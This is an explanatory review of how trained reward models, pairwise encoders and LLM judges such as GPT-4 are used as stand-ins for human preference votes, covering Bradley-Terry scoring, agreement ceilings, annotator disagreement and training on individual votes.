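# Small trained judges and GPT-4 as stand-ins for human preference

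## Small judges, language-model judges and what they stand in for

Developers of AI systems that write text need to tell whether one answer is better than another. Most requests have no answer key, so developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one each person prefers. Asking people is slow and costs money, so models called judges now do much of this work in their place. Two kinds are common. A small judge is a modest-sized model that researchers train on recorded human choices. An LLM judge is a strong general-purpose large language model (LLM), such as OpenAI's GPT-4, that receives both answers and an instruction to pick the better one.

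Suppose a user writes, "I'm trying to teach myself to have nicer handwriting. Can you help?" This prompt comes from the test set that *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) assembled for simulating human feedback cheaply. Response A offers three short exercises, and response B offers a long week-by-week plan. Ten people read both, and seven pick A while three pick B. The average human preference is the share of some stated population that would pick A. Here it is about 70%, estimated from a small sample of ten people. The three who picked B did not necessarily make a mistake, since they may just want a plan.

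Real data usually has fewer votes per comparison than this, and many collections have only one. With one vote, the handwriting example would enter the data as a win for A seven times in ten and as a win for B otherwise, and later readers couldn't tell whether the preference was narrow or overwhelming. By contrast, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) released 233,319 comparisons from annotators in five countries, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 sets of prompt and responses.

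### Where the recorded choices come from

A pairwise preference record holds a prompt, two responses and a label for the response the person picked. Picking the better response needs no grading rubric, unlike giving marks out of ten. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Chatbot Arena* that a large and varied crowd is hard to hold to one rubric.

Dubois and colleagues recruited paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. They gave 34 candidates a 25-question qualification test and kept the 16 whose choices matched the researchers' own more than 70% of the time. "Human preference" in that dataset therefore means the preference of 16 people selected partly for agreeing with the researchers. This is reasonable quality control, but it narrows the population the dataset represents.

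Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website that opened in 2023, compare models for free. A visitor types any prompt and sees two answers side by side from models that the site chooses. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the four voting buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't favor a model because of its reputation. The votes come from many more people than a hired team would include. Chiang and colleagues counted 90,051 users behind 243,329 conversations in January 2024, whereas a well-known dataset from the AI company Anthropic had 338,704 conversations from 143 people. Angelopoulos reports in *$100M in eight months* that the site, now a company called Arena, had collected more than 82 million votes by June 2026.

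Specialised work attracts fewer volunteers. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DSArena*, built a similar site for data analysis, where users bring their own datasets and compare two complete reports. The site collected 2,038 votes in four months.

### Why people cannot answer every time

The price comparison that made stand-ins attractive comes from *AlpacaFarm* (2023). Dubois and colleagues paid about $300 for 1,000 human comparisons, or $0.30 each. The same number cost $12 from the pool of prompted language models they used for evaluation, and $6 from a deliberately noisier version they used to produce training labels. Those machine prices are no longer a guide to what a judge costs, but the human price has changed less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports between $0.10 and $0.70 per labelled pair.

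Volume is probably the harder limit. The Skywork team had fewer than 20 trained annotators, who needed between ten seconds and five minutes per pair and produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week. In best-of-n sampling, a simple way to improve a system's output, the system drafts n responses to each prompt and keeps the one that a judge scores highest. Dubois and colleagues set n to 1,024 and tested on 805 prompts, which makes 824,320 responses to score. At 3,000 judgments a week, the Skywork annotators would have needed more than five years for that one experiment.

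### The two stand-ins

A small judge has between 0.1 and 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Its makers collect prompts, responses and verdicts, then train an existing open model to reproduce the verdicts, which can come from people or from another model. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) examined four widely used judges of 7 or 13 billion parameters. Only Auto-J was trained on human choices. JudgeLM and Prometheus were trained on GPT-4's verdicts, and PandaLM on GPT-3.5's. A judge trained on another model's verdicts approximates human preference only as far as that model does.

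Some small judges read both responses together and pick one. A reward model instead reads each response separately and gives it a single score, and the response with the higher score counts as preferred. This is convenient for jobs like best-of-n, since 1,024 drafts need 1,024 scores, while comparing every pair would take more than half a million comparisons.

An LLM judge needs no training for the task. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, gave the practice its usual name, "LLM-as-a-judge", and wrote a prompt that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reprints as its example. In the prompt, they tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The model writes a short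 explanation, then chooses answer A, answer B or a tie.

In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a user asks for three examples of how the US Federal Reserve's bond buying affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant, repeats three times that the money supply increases. Vicuna-13B, a version of it trained on conversations, writes a paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 picks Vicuna's answer and calls the other repetitive. Zheng and colleagues expected such verdicts to agree with human ones because developers had often already trained models like GPT-4 on human feedback. If so, an LLM judge also depends on recorded human choices, but the person using it rarely knows who made them.

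GPT-4 was the default LLM judge in 2023 and 2024, but researchers now use newer models. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot answers, compares eight LLM judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The method has changed little, but an error rate measured on GPT-4 in 2023 may be too high or too low for a current model.

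### From scores to probabilities

A score alone does not predict how a vote will split. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their head-to-head results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. For the handwriting example, a difference of 0.85 gives 1 / (1 + 0.43), or 70%, which matches the vote of seven to three. Only the difference matters, so scores of 2.00 and 1.15 give the same probability as 10.00 and 9.15.

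The formula makes the strong assumption that a single number per response captures everything about how it fares against any other. Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy* that if people prefer A to B with probability 0.6 and B to C with probability 0.7, Bradley-Terry requires that they prefer A to C with probability 0.778, because the odds multiply (1.5 times 2.33 is 3.5, and odds of 3.5 to 1 are 77.8%). The preferences of a real group need not follow this rule, and a majority can even prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

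Whether the assumption helps seems to depend on the data. Zhang and Ranganath used labels from another trained model to train a reward model and a judge that reads both responses together. On a dataset whose makers had ranked all the answers to each prompt in a single order, the reward model was slightly more accurate, 82.8% against 80.5%. On Anthropic's data, which has no such ordering, the judge was more accurate, 85.2% against 81.4%.

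The same formula ranks whole systems, with one score per system instead of one per response. A simpler summary is the win rate, the fraction of comparisons in which voters or a judge prefer a system's response to its opponent's. On DSArena, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 324 of 366 comparisons, a win rate of 88.5%. Weak opponents inflate a win rate, and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to all the votes at once corrects for that. Sun and colleagues scale the scores so that a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning a comparison. Claude Opus 5 leads the runner-up, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, by 133 points, which means odds of about 2.15 to 1, or an expected win rate of 68% against it.

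### Three jobs for a judge

Researchers use judges to label individual comparisons, to rank systems, and to provide the ground truth in experiments. A judge can be good enough for one of these uses but not another, so a claim that a judge "works" means little unless it specifies the use.

For labelling, the most important measure is agreement, the fraction of comparisons on which the judge and a person pick the same response. Sun and colleagues had three current models judge 500 of their comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 matched the human vote on 67.2%, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and GPT-5.6 Luna on 66.2%, where random guessing would give 50%. Such figures do not transfer between tasks. In *AgentAbstain*, GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. Whether an agent should have held back is probably closer to a matter of fact than which report a user likes, and a majority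 verdict is easier to match than one person's vote.

Ranking tolerates judges' errors better in one respect, because errors unrelated to which system wrote the response tend to cancel. If a judge reversed one human vote in three at random, a system with a true win rate of 70% would appear to have 57%, and one with 60% would appear to have 53%. The gap shrinks, but the order stays the same given enough comparisons. Errors that favour a particular style do not cancel, since systems differ in style. On DSArena, people chose the report with more figures 69.7% of the time, while the three judges averaged 56.7%. The judges also favoured analyses with more tool calls (steps such as running a script) more strongly than people did.

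The resulting rankings differed a good deal from the human one. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna, although their rates of agreement with people were within one percentage point of each other. Some of the difference from the human ranking may be noise, because each of the 12 models appeared in only about 83 of the 500 comparisons. Even so, a judge's rate of agreement with people is clearly a poor guide to how closely its ranking will match theirs. The AlpacaFarm evaluator agreed with people about as often, 65% of the time, but its ranking of training methods had a correlation of 0.98 with the human one, partly because the systems ranged from very weak ones to GPT-4.

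A reward model can also rank well. In July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, in which a reward model trained on millions of the site's votes casts votes on newly released models. This produces a ranking in under an hour, whereas human voting takes days. Arena trained a version on data up to the end of April 2026 and tested it on models released later. The rank correlation with the eventual human scores exceeded 0.98. Arena was testing its own product on the kind of prompts and voters that the reward model had learned from, and the result does not show whether the rankings would match the preferences of a different population.

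A judge can also serve as a preference oracle, meaning whatever an analysis treats as the true answer to which response is preferred. Zhang and Ranganath trained an oracle for each of two datasets, relabelled the data with it, trained language models on the new labels and measured win rates with the same oracle. Within such an experiment the oracle cannot be wrong, because its outputs define the true preferences. Experimenters can therefore compare a method that has access to the true preferences with one that has to estimate them, which no number of human votes would allow.

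Researchers use the word "oracle" for quite different things. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), it is a reward model built on Google's Gemini Pro. The experiment treats this model's preferences as the truth, though they match only about 75% of human labels. In *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), the oracle is GPT-4 with a prompt. The researchers chose GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 because it gave the same label twice on more than 90% of 50 test pairs, compared with about 60% for GPT-3.5. This test measures consistency, and a consistent judge can still disagree with people.

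An oracle has to get right whatever the experiment's conclusion depends on, which may not be how often it agrees with people. Dubois and colleagues found that a single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people slightly more often than their noisier simulated annotators did, but using it hid a training failure that appeared with both real human labels and the noisy annotators.

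## What average human preference means and how closely any judge can match it

Anyone who reports an average human preference has to name the population, because two panels can give unrelated scores to the same texts. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used 1,600 news summaries that a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowdworkers had each scored from 1 to 5. When an open model with 32 billion parameters scored the same summaries, its scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Each crowdworker's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other crowdworkers', so they weren't answering at random. Their scores varied with the source article and hardly at all with the system that wrote the summary, and the experts' scores predicted the crowdworkers' no better than the model's did.

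The panels also followed different procedures (the experts scored a second time after seeing each other's first scores), so expertise may not explain the gap. A researcher would have called this model a decent judge based on the expert panel alone, but useless based on the crowd panel alone.

### The agreement ceiling

Let p be the share of the named population that picks response A over response B. In the handwriting example p was about 0.7. Now draw one person at random. A judge that picks A matches that person with probability p, and a judge that picks B matches with probability 1 − p, so the best strategy is to give the majority's answer:

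best judge against a random person = max(p, 1 − p)

Two people drawn at random match when both pick A or both pick B:

one random person against another = p² + (1 − p)²

If a fraction p of people, at least half, prefer one of two answers, a judge that picks that answer agrees with a fraction p of them. When p is 0.8, the judge agrees with 80% of people, while two randomly chosen people agree with each other only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The difference is (2p − 1)(1 − p), which is zero when everyone agrees or opinion splits evenly, and reaches its maximum of 12.5 percentage points when p is 0.75.

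A real test set mixes clear comparisons with disputed ones. Suppose half have p = 0.95 and half have p = 0.6:

| Comparisons | Judge that always gives the majority answer | Two random people |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.905 |
| p = 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Half of each | 0.775 | 0.7125 |

The agreement ceiling for this test set is 77.5%. Only a judge that knows something about the individual voter could pass it.

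A judge can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with each other without being a better judge than a person is. Suppose a judge always sides with the majority on the disputed half but picks the unpopular answer on one in ten of the clear comparisons. It would match a random person 86% of the time on the clear half and 60% on the disputed half, or 73% overall. That is higher than the 71.25% agreement between people, even though this judge goes against a near-consensus twice as often as a typical person does. People are also reporting their own preferences rather than predicting the majority's, so someone who picks the less popular answer in an 80/20 split has made no mistake but still lowers the agreement between people.

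Agreement between people is a useful reference point, but researchers sometimes treat it as the most a judge could achieve. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, uses the agreement between its two annotators as the ceiling for its LLM judge. By the argument above, a judge that matches that figure may still be able to improve considerably. If two people choosing between two responses agree on a share h of comparisons, the ceiling lies between h and (1 + √(2h − 1)) / 2, which is 71% to 83% for the mixed test set.

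Estimating the ceiling more precisely takes many votes per comparison. With three votes, the majority is always at least two thirds, even when the population splits evenly, so small panels overstate agreement. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 25 votes on each of 500 response pairs, an unusually large number. Even with 25 votes, the estimate of p for a single pair has a standard error of about ten percentage points when p is near 0.6.

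### Reading AlpacaEval's 69% against 66%

*AlpacaEval*, an automatic leaderboard for chat models that uses AlpacaFarm's prompts and human votes, produced the often-repeated figures of 69% for GPT-4's agreement with people and 66% for people's agreement with each other. The figures come from about 650 instructions on which four crowdworkers had each compared two answers. The developers scored people by checking one of the four votes against the majority of the other three, and they scored each automatic judge against the same majorities.

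| Judge | Agreement with a majority of three people (%) | Judge's usual verdict differs from the human majority (%) | Single verdict differs from the judge's own usual one (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, AlpacaEval prompt | 69.2 | 28.4 | 14.6 |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 66.9 | 31.5 | 14.6 |
| One person | 65.7 | 0 by definition | 34.3 |
| Claude (2023) | 65.3 | 32.4 | 18.5 |
| Always the longer answer | 62.2 | 37.8 | 0 |
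| ChatGPT | 57.3 | 39.4 | 34.1 |

GPT-4's lead over a single person comes from its consistency. When asked four times with the answers in varying order, it disagreed with its own usual verdict 14.6% of the time, while a single crowdworker disagreed with the majority of the others 34.3% of the time. But GPT-4's usual verdict differed from the human majority on 28.4% of instructions. Part of that difference is noise, because four votes are too few to establish what a population prefers, but a judge at the agreement ceiling would differ far less.

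The best GPT-4 prompt's lead over a person is also small. It is 3.5 points, and with 650 instructions, each agreement figure has a standard error of up to 1.8 points. Always picking the longer answer scores 3.5 points below a person, and so seven points below the best GPT-4 prompt.

Scoring against a majority raises agreement for judges and people alike. In the example with p = 0.8, a majority of three picks A 89.6% of the time, so the ideal judge's agreement rises from 80% to 89.6% and a single person's rises from 68% to 73.8%. AlpacaEval's 69.2% is therefore not comparable with the 67.2% that Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached on DSArena, where the target was one person's vote. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) measured agreement among four people and an LLM judge who graded 168 images. It used Cohen's kappa, which is 0 at chance level and 1 when two raters always agree. The same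 judge's kappa was between 0.53 and 0.58 against each person separately and 0.73 against the majority of the four, which is higher than the kappa between any two of the people.

Ties change the agreement rate even more. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, collected 4,270 human verdicts, of which 2,990 named a winner. The judge matched people on 72.4% of those 2,990. When ties were included as a third possible answer, agreement fell to between 51% and 53%, depending on how small a score difference counted as a tie. Nearly all of the drop occurs because the judge's scores are almost never equal, so it misses most human ties. The best-known agreement rates, from Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench experiment, also leave out ties. In that experiment, GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

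Whether ties should count in the score depends on how the score will be used. Much of the disagreement between people is about whether a difference is worth mentioning. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), 63% of the conflicts over a pair were between one annotator who called a tie and another who picked a side. When both picked a side, they agreed well. The researchers had already excluded one of their six annotators for agreeing less with the rest, which also raises measured agreement.

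### Judges and people on disputed items

An overall figure mixes items on which everyone agrees with items on which hardly anyone does. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) separated the two for LLM judges of software-engineering work by reanalysing three earlier studies, using the judge reported as best in each. GPT-4-turbo had scored 1,163 code summaries, with three human raters per summary. GPT-4 had scored 400 commit messages, which are programmers' short notes explaining a change, with six raters. Mistral Large had scored the readability of 124 code snippets, with nine.

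The usual method measures how well the judge agrees with the median of all the human scores, then compares that with how well individual people agree with each other. This favours the judge, because a median is less noisy than any one person's scores. He and colleagues instead held out each rater in turn and compared that person's scores with the median of the others, so that both people and the judge were measured against a median. Statistical tests for whether a model may replace an annotator use similar held-out comparisons. The agreement measure here is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for chance agreement.

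| Task and criterion | Judge against median | Person against person | Person against median of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code summaries, adequacy (Java) | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Code summaries, adequacy (Python) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Commit messages, what changed | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Commit messages, why it changed | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Code readability | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.40 |

The judge appears to beat people on two of these rows, but only with the raw reference, not the matched one. On readability, the remaining human lead is too uncertain to count as established.

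He and colleagues then sorted the items by how much the raters agreed. The judges fall short most clearly where people are unanimous. On code summaries to which all three raters gave the same adequacy score, GPT-4-turbo's alpha was 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python. Disputed items seem to show the reverse. On the 200 commit messages whose "why" scores spread over two points or more, GPT-4's agreement with the median was 0.63, while people's agreement with each other was 0.40. Most of that 0.24 lead (before rounding) arose because GPT-4 was compared with the median and people were compared with each other. A held-out person compared with the median of the others reached 0.57, leaving GPT-4 a statistically insignificant lead of 0.06. When three raters' scores were used to select the disputed messages and the other three raters' scores were used for the comparison, the lead was 0.03. GPT-4 did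 keep a small but significant lead of 0.07 when He and colleagues compared it with each rater individually.

With the matched reference, GPT-4-turbo still led people on disputed code summaries, by 0.43 on adequacy in both languages. This is probably because of how the items were chosen. Suppose a researcher keeps only the comparisons on which two particular people picked different responses. Those two then agree 0% of the time, while any third voter matches one of them every time and so scores 50% on average. The third voter looks much better than either of them, even without better judgment.

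He and colleagues checked for this effect by putting a person in the judge's place. They held out one rater and used the other two raters' judgments to determine which summaries were disputed. The held-out rater "beat" the others by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 under the same conditions. An apparently superhuman result on disputed items therefore needs this control to be credible.

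Newer models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.8 improved on GPT-4 at judging what a commit message reports (0.54 against 0.41) but did worse at judging why the change was made (0.60 against 0.75). Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 showed no consistent gain either. He and colleagues reused, word for word, prompts that the original researchers had picked for older models, so the test may understate what the newer ones can do.

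For cases that need a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. For each item, let C be the average distance between two raters' scores, D the average distance between the judge's score and the raters', and R the average distance for a scorer that draws at random from the overall spread of human scores. Each item gets the weight w = max(0, R − C), and

score = Σ w(R − D) / Σ w(R − C)

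The result is 0 for random scoring and 1 for the human reference. In the worked example, all five scores are equally common overall. Three raters give one item 5, 5 and 5, so R is 2, C is 0 and the weight is 2. They give another item 4, 4 and 3, for a weight of 0.67. A third item, with scores of 1, 3 and 5, gets no weight because the raters are further apart than random scores would be. A judge that gives 4 to both of the first two items scores 0.60. Despite its name, the measure can exceed 1. On the item with 4, 4 and 3, the judge's 4 is closer to the raters on average (0.33) than they are to each other (0.67), for the same reason that a majority judge beats a random person. One multi-agent judge scored 1.13 on code readability.

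### Whether a recorded vote is a preference at all

The derivation above assumes that each vote expresses a real preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training assistants on human choices.) The paper draws on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave largely unrelated answers when asked the same political question at different times. Some respondents have no opinion and answer to be cooperative. Others form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. Still others consistently interpret a word like "helpful" in their own way, so repeating the question does not reveal the problem. If preference data contains many such responses, a judge that reproduces them has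 learned less about human values than its agreement figure suggests.

The same person can give very different ratings to identical or nearly identical items. In PRISM, a dataset of 0-to-100 ratings, one annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. When the same person rated two near-duplicate items, the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 19.9% of cases in PRISM and 35.7% in PluriHarms.

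The numbers support a weaker claim than the examples do. In four of the seven pairs of requests behind the PluriHarms figure, one request really was more harmful, so some of the differences in ratings were appropriate. On the three equivalent pairs, 70.8% of ratings were within 15 points of each other and 16.7% differed by more than 30. Ghafouri and colleagues also classed 57% of 44 repeated PRISM ratings as having no attitude behind them, but they had selected those 44 for being inconsistent, so the share is not a rate for the whole dataset.

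Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms reversed the majority's harm verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent annotators rated content about 13 points more harmful on average. This gap may partly reflect how people use the scale, since someone who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would produce better reward models, and they accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task than rating an abstract quality.

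*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge 75 pairs of chatbot responses a second time after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response much better and 58.6% where they had called it slightly better. The formula for two random people also works for one person asked twice. If people pick their usual favourite 80% of the time, they will make the same choice twice 68% of the time. No judge could then match more than about 80% of their votes, even if it always picked each participant's usual favourite. This figure is rough because the sample is tiny and participants could also answer "about the same".

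To test how firmly people hold to a choice, *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) asked 50 annotators to pick between responses, then secretly swapped the chosen response for the rejected one four times per annotator. Thirty-nine noticed none of the swaps. This suggests that they were weakly attached to their choices or remembered them poorly. The original choices were not necessarily arbitrary, though, since some participants who missed a swap still gave reasons that fitted the response they had first chosen.

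Unstable votes can add up to a stable average. *LLMAdBench* repeatedly split its human votes into random halves, and the preferences estimated from the two halves had a reliability of about 0.97. Random variation in votes lowers the maximum agreement a judge can reach, but it cancels out of a large average, as a judge's random errors do. Shared reactions to wording or layout don't cancel out, and a judge can gain agreement by reproducing them. So the objection is most serious for abstract or value-laden ratings, and it matters less for an average over many choices between clearly different answers.

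### When people disagree for good reasons

An 80/20 split can arise in two ways. Four fifths of the population may always prefer A and the rest always B, or everyone may pick A four times out of five. In both cases p is the same, and a judge without information about who is voting can reach at most 80% agreement on average. A judge given that information could reach 100% in the first case, but still only 80% in the second.

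Much disagreement between annotators looks like a difference in taste. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained the individual votes behind two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose makers had published only combined labels. Annotators picked opposite sides on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, leaving out pairs with only ties or slight preferences. The researchers read samples of these disagreements by hand and found differences over length in 38% and 44%, but errors in the responses in only 14% and 24%. Ambiguous prompts accounted for about a fifth. For example, when a user wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one response described the database and the other acted as the server. The categories involve judgment, and the researchers' own coding agreed only moderately (kappa of about 0.6), but errors clearly caused only a minority of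 the disagreements.

Both kinds of judge tend to miss such splits. On MultiPref, an LLM judge declared a winner in 73.8% of the pairs on which people disagreed and 73.1% of those on which they agreed. Ordinary reward models also gave similarly large score differences for both sets of pairs. They did so even when Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained them on every individual vote instead of the majority label, although a Bradley-Terry model could in principle predict a probability close to 50% for a divided pair.

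Their alternative reward model predicts a mean and a variance for each response's score, so it can represent a response that some people love and others dislike. On MultiPref, it picked the preferred response as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). It was better than the ordinary model at detecting disagreement, but still weak. Given one pair of responses that people disagreed about and one that they agreed about, it ranked the first as more divisive 61.5% of the time, compared with 45.8% for the ordinary model and 50% for guessing.

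A judge that misses a split among annotators can penalise a system for following a deliberate policy on disputed requests. When annotators disagreed over whether a model should have complied or refused, the LLM judge favoured the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This avoids penalising a defensible policy, but it also raises measured agreement, so a score from the filtered benchmark is weak evidence of how a judge handles the excluded prompts.

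### Predicting one person instead of the average

If people's preferences differ, a judge might be more accurate when it knows whose preference it is predicting. He, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PERSONAJUDGE* with 32 trained annotators and 4,200 judgments, each a choice of A, B or neutral. They showed an LLM judge up to eight of an annotator's earlier judgments, in some conditions with a transcript of the annotator explaining them. The recommended setup, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the explanations, raised accuracy from 48.2% to 58.1% on harmlessness and from 50.0% to 55.8% on helpfulness.

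The gain seems to reflect only a limited ability to predict individual preferences. When someone disagreed with the majority, the simulations predicted that person's answer about 36% of the time, averaged across all setups, compared with 33% for guessing among three options. They also did not significantly outperform always predicting a person's most frequent answer. Using the majority label of an item's three annotators would have matched about 80% of individual judgments on harmlessness and 77% on helpfulness, though each person's own vote counts towards that majority. The models in *PERSONAJUDGE* are old, and newer ones may predict better from the same examples.

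Results differ when people judge responses that concern them personally. The 87 participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to their stored personal details and one without. On the 291 comparisons with a strong preference, an LLM judge that could also read those details predicted the person's choice 59.6% of the time. A simple model that weighs 12 features, such as unwarranted personal assumptions, reached 72.8%. It learned its weights from other participants, so it captured what people in general want from personalised answers rather than one user's quirks. Its accuracy is almost the same as the 73.9% rate at which people repeated their own strong preferences, though by the bound given earlier, a perfect predictor could reach up to about 85%.

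Users can also state what they want in the prompt, which removes some of the disagreement. For each of 1,097 tasks, Zhou and Li (2026, *RMGAP*) wrote four responses in different styles, then rewrote the prompt so that exactly one style fitted. A request about armed robbery might call for a precise legal definition or for an explanation to teenagers at a safety workshop. The best of 24 reward models picked the fitting response in 70% of pairs and ranked it first of four in 49% of cases, compared with 50% and 25% for guessing. Zhou and Li determined the correct answers by how they built the prompts, not by human votes, but the errors are hard to attribute to divided opinion because each prompt specified the preference.

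## Training a small judge on preference data

Besides reward models, the two common forms of small judge are pairwise encoders, which read both answers together and output a preference, and generative judges, which write a verdict, usually with an explanation. A judge's form limits what it can represent, no matter how good its training data is.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. A reward model can't represent this cycle, because r(A) would have to be higher than r(B), r(B) higher than r(C), and r(C) higher than r(A). If it trains on equally many votes for each pair, the best it can do is give all three answers the same score and predict 50% for each pair. A judge that reads both answers together can predict 60%. However, a reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect the result. Zhang and Ranganath's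 results suggest that reading the answers together helps on some datasets but not others.

The best-known pairwise encoder is PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. An encoder is a language model that takes in a whole text at once and turns it into numbers, instead of writing a continuation. PairRM's design comes from PairRanker, which Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023) built in *LLM-Blender* to choose among the outputs of 11 chat models. PairRanker joins the prompt and two answers into one sequence, so the network can compare passages across the two answers. It then gives each answer a score that applies only to this pairing, and the difference between the scores is its confidence that one answer is better. The order of the answers can still affect the scores, so Jiang and colleagues shuffled it during training.

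Ranking eleven answers this way means comparing 55 pairs, which takes 110 runs if each pair appears in both orders. A faster method goes through the list once, keeping the better answer each time, and needs only ten comparisons. But if the preferences are cyclic, the winner depends on which answer comes first in the list. Jiang and colleagues got their best rankings by adding up each answer's margins over all the pairs.

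PairRanker learned from BARTScore, an automatic measure of similarity to a reference answer, rather than from preferences. PairRM learned from six preference datasets, including Anthropic's dialogues and Chatbot Arena votes. LLM-Blender's documentation for the model, *Pairwise Reward Model for LLMs (PairRM)*, describes all six as human-preference data, but language models labelled at least one of them, UltraFeedback. PairRM also accepts at most 412 tokens (word fragments) of each answer, or roughly 300 English words. Many chat answers are longer than that, so users may need to check how much of each answer PairRM processes.

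A generative judge can follow instructions about what to value, and a person can read its reasons, but writing the reasons takes time. In *JudgeLM*, Zhu, Wang and Wang (2023) trained their judge to give scores before reasons, so that users can stop it once they have the scores. The 7-billion-parameter version could then judge 5,000 pairs in three minutes on eight A100 graphics processors.

Votes don't come with explanations, so most developers of generative judges have GPT-4 write the training explanations. *Beyond Scalar Reward Model* (2024) describes a way to avoid this. The judge writes several judgments of each labelled pair. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse texts, then trains the judge to favour judgments that reach the recorded choice over those that don't. Only the verdict determines which judgments are favoured, so a poor argument for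 the recorded choice is rewarded as much as a good one.

### Labels that preserve the split

A judge can estimate the average human preference directly if it trains on individual votes. Let q be its predicted probability that a person picks A. The usual training penalty, log loss, is −ln q if the person picks A and −ln(1 − q) if the person picks B. In the handwriting example, where seven people pick A and three pick B, the average penalty is

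L(q) = −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q)

Its slope is −0.7/q + 0.3/(1 − q), which is zero when 0.7(1 − q) = 0.3q, so q = 0.7. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so this is the only minimum. Replacing 0.7 with any other share p gives a minimum at q = p.

| Predicted probability of A | Average loss on the ten votes | Loss on the majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.70 | 0.611 | 0.357 |
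| 0.90 | 0.765 | 0.105 |
| 0.99 | 1.389 | 0.010 |

If the researcher replaces the ten votes with the majority's choice, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. The judge then learns to predict which answer has a majority, because a 51/49 split and a 99/1 split produce the same label. A single verdict from another model causes the same problem, since the judge learns how likely that model is to pick A.

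One vote per pair is enough to train the judge. If 70% of voters prefer A, a randomly chosen voter picks A 70% of the time, so single votes on many similar comparisons give the same average loss as ten votes on each. A reward model can be trained the same way, with q, the predicted probability that A is preferred, set to the logistic function of the score difference. However, it can match the true vote shares only if they fit the Bradley-Terry model.

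A judge trained on individual votes can learn what share of the votes a response would get, but it doesn't always do so. A large model can memorise a single vote, and predicting 0% or 100% then minimises the loss on that vote. The reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on individual votes still failed to recognise pairs on which the votes were divided.

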